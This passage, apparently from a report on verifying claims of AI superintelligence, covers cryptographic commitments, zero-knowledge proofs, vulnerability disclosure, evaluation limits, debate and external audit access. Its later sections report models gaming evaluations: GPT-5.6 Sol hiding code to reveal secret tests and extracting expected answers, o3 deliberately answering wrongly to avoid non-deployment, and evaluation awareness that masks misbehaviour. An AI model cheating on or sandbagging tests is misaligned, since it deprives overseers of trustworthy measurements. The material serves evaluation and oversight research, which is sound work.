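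The random number matters when the text is easy to guess. Without it, if *m* were just the name of one of 10,000 well-known programs, a rival could hash all 10,000 names and see which code matched.

An opened commitment proves that the claimant had the text by the date others first saw the code. The text could still be false, or a hired expert could have written it without any AI. The claimant may also have made other commitments and discarded them. For example, someone could commit separately to all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses, open the correct one afterwards, and never mention the other 1,023. A public list of every commitment protects against this if the claimant can't delete the failures.

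### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment proves nothing about its contents until the claimant opens it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 1986, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a simple one built from commitments.

The claimant and the doubter both have a map of towns and roads, and the claimant says it knows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. On a large map such a trip can be extremely hard to find, but it is easy to check. Each round has three steps:

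1. The claimant secretly gives the towns new names at random. It draws up a table with a cell for every pair of new names, containing 1 if a road joins the two towns and 0 if none does, and commits to each cell separately.
2. The doubter tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the claimant opens every cell and the list of new names, and the doubter checks that the table shows the original map. On tails, the claimant opens only the cells along its round trip, and the doubter checks that they all contain 1 and form a single loop through every town.

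A claimant who knows no such trip can commit to the real map and fail on tails, or commit to a false map with a loop drawn in and fail on heads, so it gets caught half the time. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, whereas an honest claimant passes every time. The doubter learns nothing about the trip, because heads shows only the map that both already had, and tails shows a loop through names that mean nothing without the list. Without the random numbers in the commitments, the doubter could hash 0 and 1 and read the whole table.

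The protocol also works for claims unrelated to maps, because a computer can translate any claim of the form "I have a file that this public program accepts" into a puzzle about a round trip. Cryptographers use more efficient translations in practice. A developer could prove that it has the key to a given scrambled page, a Lean proof of a given theorem below a given length, or an input that lets an attacker take control of a given version of a program. Cryptographers have produced such proofs for known flaws in real software, including Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a library that much of the web relied on. These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to cover every step the program takes.

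Many capability claims don't fit this form. No public program can check whether a research strategy is good. A file also can't show that no human helped, or that the system succeeds in 80% of cases. Zero-knowledge proofs can therefore support only a small part of a claim of superintelligence.

### Telling the people who can fix it

People who find software flaws usually rely on a simpler practice called coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the software's maintainers, give them time to fix the flaw, and publish the details later. Anthropic describes the convention as publication after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Its own policy shortens the target to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.

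This practice also produces evidence about the finder's abilities. The maintainers see the full details, know the software better than almost anyone, and have no reason to flatter the finder. Everyone else can check the claim once the details are public.

Anthropic has used coordinated disclosure for thousands of flaws under Project Glasswing. It announced the project on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, received access, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff searched for flaws. They put a program in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and pointed each copy of the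 model at a different file. Another copy then filtered out trivial findings.

They reported flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and said the model found nearly all of them without human help after the first prompt. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. They said the run that found it cost under $50, but was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000. Because the flaws were previously unknown, the model couldn't have memorised them from its training data.

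More than 99% of the flaws still had no fix, so the team couldn't describe them. The team admitted that this made some claims hard to verify, and published 15 hashes as commitments. These commitments covered, among other things, attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptography libraries. The team promised to open each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw, but conceded that the committed files "could be empty" for all a reader could tell. All 15 were unopened on 17 July, which was within the deadline for any flaw reported after early March. It is unclear whether Anthropic has opened them since.

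One of the flaws behind the team's April hashes may now be public. The team had described a flaw in an unnamed "memory-safe" virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers apart on a shared cloud computer. The flaw let a malicious customer write to the host's memory. Anthropic later published a flaw of this kind in Firecracker, a monitor written in the memory-safe language Rust. The resemblance suggests that they are the same flaw, but only revealing what was hashed would prove that the team had the Firecracker flaw in April.

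A larger ledger followed in May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relayed that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by the ledger's launch, and that 97 of the flaws had fixes. In its update of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 reported flaws, 629 of them with fixes, and the ledger contained 7,349 hashes. By then Anthropic had revealed at least 98 findings by name, with public advisories. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check a revealed finding by downloading the underlying document, computing its hash and comparing the result with the ledger. Although the document's listed contents include no separate random number, nobody could realistically guess the long description and creation time they do include.

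The ledger partly solves the problem of discarded commitments, because Anthropic says it never removes a hash. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Together they make up 28% of the ledger. Outsiders can therefore see how often Anthropic dropped an entry, but if it did so before revealing the finding, they see only a hash and a date and can't tell what was wrong.

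The dates are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and says this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove a date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by September, in bulk, so the listed reveal dates didn't match the days the findings appeared. At that time the dashboard reported 421 fixed flaws and the ledger showed 202.

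Outside assessments of the findings differ, apparently depending on who made them. The security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88% of cases. But Garrity calculated that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and examined 34. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones. The maintainers' results may not conflict with the firms', because Anthropic sends many reports to maintainers without outside review, and Stenberg's could have been among them. Maintainers also apply their own rules about what counts as serious, but they are more independent than the firms Anthropic hired.

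Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that Anthropic was withholding the details and just saying "trust us", which he called "a big problem" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security). By November this objection was somewhat weaker, because the 629 fixes show that Claude models found hundreds of real flaws, and anyone can examine the 98 named ones. But those 98 are about 2% of the flaws Anthropic says it has reported, and Anthropic largely decides the order in which the rest become public. Garrity also found 18 revealed flaws that had a fix before Anthropic reported them, so other people had probably found at least some of these without Mythos.

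The practice can also work outside software. When staff working with Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June. It notified the US standards institute's public mailing list when it published the results.

### What rivals learn from a bare proof

All these methods hide how the claimant got a result, but they reveal that the result exists. That knowledge can help a rival, as it helped Tartaglia beat Fiore. Tartaglia later wrote that he had looked so hard for a way to solve cubic equations because he had heard that Fiore had one. Fiore had kept the formula secret, but by boasting about it he let Tartaglia know that the search was worth the effort.

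Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose a search for an attack costs $10 million, succeeds half the time if the attack exists, and yields something worth $100 million. A rival who thinks there is a 5% chance that the attack exists won't search, because the expected return is only $2.5 million. After a convincing proof, the expected return rises to $50 million, and every rival who can afford the search will start one.

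Vague hints can send people looking in the wrong place. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), people speculated for days about a discovery that could make modern cryptography useless before Anthropic published its theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption on 30 November.

A published software fix can reveal how to attack the flaw it repairs. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from a flaw's public identifier and the code change that repaired it. This autumn an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in Linux that could give an attacker full control of some servers, and Linux's developers published a four-line fix in mid-October. At the end of the month, two major suppliers of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still hadn't finished their updates. By early November the security researcher Marcus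 Hutchins had seen somebody scanning the internet, apparently for this flaw, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). There was no sign of mass attacks yet. Coordinated disclosure reduces this danger by giving defenders a head start, but the head start ends when the fix becomes public, even if many users haven't installed it.

Publishing figures about a capability also helps rivals. Hackaday reports that in October OpenAI ran an unreleased model against Linux and obtained 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million. Each attack gives an ordinary user full control of the system. Outsiders need the cost and the number of attacks to judge the model, but a hostile intelligence service with a similar model would use the same figures to plan its budget.

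It is hard to say how much these disclosures add to what rivals would have found anyway. A security firm reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to Schneier on Security. Mythos may have been less exceptional than Anthropic claimed, or a flaw may be much easier to find once someone has named the program that contains it. During OpenAI's ten-day search, other contributors fixed more than 100 additional Linux flaws of the same type, which suggests that many people were already looking.

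Claimants can reduce the hazard by saying less about what they have committed to. In April, Anthropic labelled its 15 hashes by type of target, which made them more interesting to both doubters and attackers. Its later ledger shows only a hash and a date until the maintainer knows about the flaw. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the claimant has an attack on at least one of 200 programs without revealing which one.

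Proving a capability carries little risk when rivals already believe it exists. Since the spring of 2026, few developers can have doubted that AI models find old software flaws, so another proof would tell them little. The risk is greatest when most experts think the capability is impossible, such as a practical attack on a standard cipher. Even a proof that reveals no details could start a race to find the attack before the cipher is replaced. The claimant should therefore run the challenge test in private and delay any public proof until the replacement is in place.

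## Testing a system that may outperform or mislead its testers

A doubter who creates an encryption key and asks the claimant to find it can check the answer however capable the system is, because the doubter already knows the key. Most AI tests lack this advantage because they rely on people to write the correct answers in advance or judge the system's answers afterwards, which works only while those people are at least as good at the task as the system. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

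### Why a test shows only a minimum

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can put a lower bound on a system's abilities but never an upper one. Solving a task without help shows that a system can do it, but a system that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, different tools or more time.

In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data than its reserved memory can hold. It exploited 5% of them. Researchers on a project called Naptime then put the same model in a better harness, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Reporting 5% as the model's limit would therefore have understated its ability by a factor of 20.

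METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published guidelines in 2024 for narrowing the gap between what a model does in tests and what it could do. Evaluators first practise on a separate set of tasks and sort the model's failures. Some are easy to fix, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and evaluators should fix these or count the run as a success. Others, such as muddled reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to fix these on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain in the real test. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR described its advice as informed guesswork. The declaration also depends on what the evaluators can think of, so it becomes less reassuring as the system gets further ahead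 of them.

How much it matters if evaluators miss an ability depends on who might use it. If the worry is criminals, evaluators only have to be better than criminals at eliciting the ability, and they can have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. A system acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human knows how to elicit.

A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous rests on assumptions, which *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says developers should state and defend. It assumes that the evaluators thought of every route to the harm and drew out the model's full ability. It also assumes that any model able to do the dangerous task could pass the test tasks, but a system that works in unfamiliar ways might do the first without being able to do the second.

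### When the answer key runs out

Human graders can misjudge a system that outperforms them. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines people in 1970 ranking chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. The ranking would have been about right for decades but unreliable by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters choose are not always the ones that win.

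An answer key that contains errors can rank a better system below a worse one. Suppose specialists write a key for 1,000 hard diagnoses and get 900 of them right. A system that is always right would score 90%, while one that reproduces the specialists' judgement, mistakes included, would score 100%. Testers could not tell from the scores alone that the ranking was wrong.

Manheim describes a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can. This counts as a false alarm when judged against the doctors' labels. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, which would show that the system was right, but only if somebody goes back to check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the system recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they won't prescribe it, so nobody will observe whether it would have worked.

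Even with a flawless answer key, a test can't measure differences in ability among those who get full marks. When the best students and the best models both get full marks in a mathematics contest, their scores can't show whether the models are slightly better than the students or far better.

### Contests with a clear winner

Chess players solved this problem by letting programs play each other. The referee only has to know the rules, and the results go into the Elo rating system, which turns the gap *d* between two players' ratings into an expected score:

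E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a rating gap of 400, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Over 100 games it should score about 91 points.

Once a system wins all its matches against humans, those matches show only the minimum gap between them. Suppose it beats the world champion 100 times in a row. At 95% confidence, its expected score is at least 97%, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 Elo rating points, but the true gap could be 2,000. To measure the gap, testers need opponents of intermediate strength. If one program is 400 points above the champion, a second is 400 above the first, and the secret system is 400 above the second, the gaps add up to 1,200 points, an expected score of 99.9% against the champion. Manheim notes that people know from rankings of this kind that chess programs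 took about a decade after Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to become wildly better than the best humans.

The addition assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones, which isn't always true. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The programs won by exploiting a type of position that KataGo misplayed, but were otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs could beat them easily. A superhuman rating is therefore good evidence of how a system performs against the kinds of opponents it has faced, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

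Contests suit computer security, where one system can attack a network that another defends, and perhaps trading and negotiation. They don't suit most of science and government, where there is no opponent and no set end point at which to judge a winner.

### Outcomes that need no judge

People can also score forecasts they couldn't have made themselves. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

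If each event in a set has a 90% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 90% will average a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), and one who always says 70% will average 0.13. About 36 independent questions are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. But a forecaster who always says 85% will average 0.0925, and it takes about 576 questions to distinguish that score from 0.09 by the same standard. Where chance dominates, the gap disappears, because nobody can average better than 0.25 on a fair coin. A superintelligent forecaster might therefore only just beat the best humans, and testers could infer little about its intelligence from a narrow win.

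Researchers can measure a system's effects by counting money as well as events. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. UK AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Counting donations compares the systems directly with skilled people, without anyone having to judge whose arguments were better. The result doesn't show that the same systems would be three times as good at changing votes, since people may part with small sums of money more readily than they change their vote.

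Trial conditions can also hide a system's superiority. Driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but they keep to the speed limit. Manheim points out that their record can't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

### Using one strong system to check another

The persuasion result casts doubt on any test in which a person judges whether a system's arguments are sound. One remedy, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018), is to have two equally strong AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, with each rewarded only for winning.

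A dispute over a long sum shows why this might work. Two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to look up only one number. She asks each system for its subtotals for the first and second halves. If each system's subtotals add up to its own total, the two systems must disagree about at least one half, so she picks that half and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and looking it up shows her which system lied, without her having to compute the full sum.

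Few important questions can be divided into parts so neatly. An argument about economic policy may contain a flaw that neither debater can find, and if the debaters are copies of the same model, they may share a mistaken belief and leave it unchallenged.

Experiments have given debate moderate support. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, presumably because the honest side gained more from the extra skill. But debaters could quote the story to judges who hadn't read it, and quotations can't make up for the lower ability of a judge facing a superintelligent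 system. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this harder case with models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than leaving the judge to answer alone when the debaters had a hidden text, but the results of that comparison were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic.

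Prover-verifier training tries to make a strong system's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. They repeated this in rounds so that the verifier kept learning from the prover's latest solutions. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. The training needed problems with known answers, in this case school arithmetic, and nobody has such answers for the questions on which a superintelligent system would be most useful.

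### How measurement reached its ceiling

METR's best-known measurement uses tasks that a computer can score, which avoids the need for human judges. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do software tasks while METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same shape as the one used for Elo ratings, with tasks in place of opponents.

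It has the same weakness, because METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein warning that the measurement was noisy. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

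That model caused a different problem in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon then depended almost entirely on how the staff scored these runs:

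| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calculates that the highest value is nearly seven working weeks. The lowest is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating. Cheating also undermines the lower bound on a model's ability, normally the reliable part of a test result, because evaluators who miss the cheating will credit the model with a skill it may not have.

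METR didn't consider any of these values robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. That was reasonable, but the same reasoning would be much weaker if a developer claimed to have broken the trend in secret, because the developer would be supplying the scores and disputing the trend.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6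 months. At that pace, if the longest tasks in a set were four times as long as the best model can manage, models would catch up with them in about seven months. Making longer tasks is slow and expensive, because timing a month-long task means paying an expert to work on it for a month. For some tasks, METR already uses experts' estimates instead.

The choice of tasks affects even the trend. When METR changed its task pool in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

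Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* repeats differences that METR itself lists, including that the tasks involve no other people or agents and seldom punish a single mistake. Developers' internal figures support this doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. When he extrapolates from benchmarks instead, he gets values 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR times people new to a project, and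 insiders can be up to ten times faster. Even so, a secret model's benchmark score probably overstates how much real work it could do unsupervised.

### When the model recognises the test

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable. A developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold might train a model to fail particular tests, but a model can also sandbag without such training. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, OpenAI's o3 read in a document that models with high chemistry scores wouldn't be deployed, and then deliberately gave some wrong answers.

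In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues describe a UK AISI test of how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. No method based only on outputs detected a sandbagging model that imitated a weaker one. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart identify a more basic limit, which is that evaluators can't train a model on correct demonstrations of something no human can do.

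Sandbagging is easier for a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested. Developers reported in 2026 that several models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, had speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test. Such speculation can change a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. When they deleted the passages about being tested, the rate at which the model secretly broke its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so a tester relying on the first figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

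A system that can recognise tests undermines the usual statistics of safety testing. By the same calculation that bounds a success rate after a run of failures, 60 independent trials without misbehaviour limit the failure rate to about 4.9% at 95% confidence, assuming the system behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If it instead recognises a fraction *r* of tests and always behaves well in those, the 60 clean trials limit its failure rate in ordinary use only to 4.9%/(1 − *r*). That limit is about 10% if it recognises half the tests and about 49% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the trials give no limit, however many are run.

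The rates measured so far look less alarming. Anthropic examined the internal computations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated without saying so in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in which it mentioned this. If *r* were 6.5%, the limit would rise only from 4.9% to 5.2%. This is reassuring only if Anthropic's tools caught nearly every case and recognition is spread evenly across the tests. A model might recognise the most dangerous-looking tests, which evaluators care about most, far more often than the rest.

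A clean record could also mean that a model has learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults.

### What a look inside the model can add

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators with only black-box access, who see just a model's inputs and outputs, should always assume evaluation awareness is present. It wants them to have white-box access, which also covers the model's internal computations. It bases this argument on the experiments. Reading a model's raw reasoning reveals awareness that the model puts into words, and editing that reasoning shows whether the awareness changes behaviour. Unspoken awareness shows up only in the activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers.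 Apollo argues that it is easier to train a model to produce harmless-looking text than to remove the signal from its activations.

Evaluators could then alter a model's internal activity as well as observe it. When Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so that the models would treat a test more like real use, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to make such changes too.

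The evidence that outsiders need this access for the tests Apollo describes is fairly strong, although Apollo's business is such testing and it would benefit from the access. But white-box methods are still immature. Another of Anthropic's tools, which translates activations into words, found signs of awareness of being tested 16% of the time when the model's output didn't mention it. That is well above the 6.5%, and nobody knows the true rate to check either figure against. Researchers build many of these detectors from pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, so a detector may miss a model that recognises tests by a cue the researchers didn't think of. Weakening an internal pattern may also disturb other parts of the model's processing, and some of the extra misbehaviour would then come from the intervention.

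White-box access also helps evaluators detect dishonesty more than it helps them measure ability. A model's activations can suggest that it is holding back, but nobody knows how to determine everything a model could do from its weights. An evaluator with full access to a superintelligent system would still be unable to put an upper bound on its abilities.

### Which claims a weaker evaluator can settle

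A weaker evaluator can confirm that a system is superhuman at a specific task if the task has a winner, a measurable outcome or an answer that a machine can check, such as a formal proof. For example, an evaluator could test the claim that a system finds more exploitable flaws than the best professional teams in programs chosen by outsiders. The evaluator must catch cheating and run enough trials, but doesn't have to understand how the system finds the flaws.

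The evaluator can also refute claims that specify a success rate. If a developer says that its system solves 80% of a class of problems, and the system solves only 30 of 50 drawn at random, the claim is almost certainly false, because a system with an 80% success rate would score that low in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The developer can't easily blame poor elicitation if it supplied the prompts and the harness.

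Claims to superiority in nearly all fields are easier to refute than to confirm, because a few clear failures in important fields are enough to refute them. METR's November tests found some. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if human graders might not recognise a superhuman design, they could run a proposed evaluation and see whether it separated strong models from weak ones. These results are good evidence that the models METR tested were not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. METR tested public models, however, so the results are weak evidence about systems that developers keep to themselves.

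Some claims can be confirmed but are too vague to refute. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Because he didn't say which domains he meant, success in one suitable contest could confirm his claim, but no failure could refute it.

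A weaker evaluator can neither confirm nor refute a claim that a system gives better strategic advice than any human, at least until the results of that advice are known. The same is true of many denials. If a developer says that its secret model is not superintelligent and the model does poorly in every test, the model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have failed to draw it out, or the model may be hiding it. A convincing success would refute the denial, but further failures would leave all three explanations possible.

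## What access independent evaluators and auditors need

METR could run its November tests because the models were already on sale. To test a secret model, an evaluator needs permission from the developer, who decides what the evaluator sees, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. An auditor, who checks a developer's claims and controls against a standard, also needs records and interviews with staff.

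### The model, the information and the time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. The paper is about testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, but someone checking a claim of superintelligence would need the same three things.

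With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning. The developer may also switch off the filters that block harmful requests, or supply a version that it never trained to refuse them. This access is enough to confirm that a system can do a task, but not that it can't. The risk to the developer is fairly small, although a dishonest evaluator could misuse the version without refusal training.

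Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. Further training can show that a low score came from a refusal rather than a lack of ability. The evaluator also sees the probability the model gave to each possible next fragment of text, which helps in checking claims about rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box evaluator would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the answer's likelihood in a single run, but must know its wording in advance, so the method doesn't work for answers the evaluator couldn't have written. The probabilities can also reveal trade secrets, because an expert can use them to work out parts of the model's design.

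White-box access lets an evaluator see all of the model's internal activity and change it, which gives the best chance of finding hidden abilities or evaluation awareness. It is also the riskiest kind of access for the developer, since an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

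Evaluators need information about the model's training data, how it is set up for users, its safeguards and the developer's own tests. They can use the training data to check whether the model had already seen the test questions, and the developer's own results to check whether it published only the good ones. Developers often give assurances without the supporting information. For example, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results, but METR would have needed the full reports to check this. However, fuller disclosure could help rivals copy the training data or help attackers get past the safeguards.

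Evaluators often have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or find out why a test failed. A longer evaluation may delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators end up testing a version nobody uses.

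Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) gives black-box access and minimal information. Outsiders can confirm abilities that are easy to draw out and find obvious dangers.
- AL2 gives grey-box access and substantial information. Outsiders can also check whether a poor result reflects the model's real ability.
- AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. Outsiders can also compare the developer's published results with its full records and look for sandbagging.

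The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. Charnock and colleagues argue that AL1 is the minimum the EU code requires and that developers could already offer AL2 safely. They also warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, an evaluator with the whole training set but only black-box access would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

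### Allowing for a dishonest developer

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers how far outsiders can rely on an auditor's conclusion if the company might be careless or lying. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that it calls very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Deception the auditor would catch | Estimated cost |
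|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Almost none, beyond glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, records of computing use, wider interviews | Cherry-picked results, and practices that differ from policy in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
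| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, internal messages about safety, anything else the auditor asks for | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

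At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of its tests and compare statistical "signatures" to check that the model they are auditing is the one in use. They still have to assume that the rest resembles the sample.

AAL-3 relies on compute accounting, which means tracking what all of a company's processors are doing. A company with 100,000 processors, for example, has 216 million processor-hours available over 90 days. If its records explain only 194 million, the auditor should ask whether the other 22 million went into a model the company did not disclose. This method works only if the records are accurate, so AAL-4 auditors would also check the records by taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and by paying rewards to whistleblowers. Several separate teams would do the work so that a single dishonest or incompetent auditor could not compromise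 the result.

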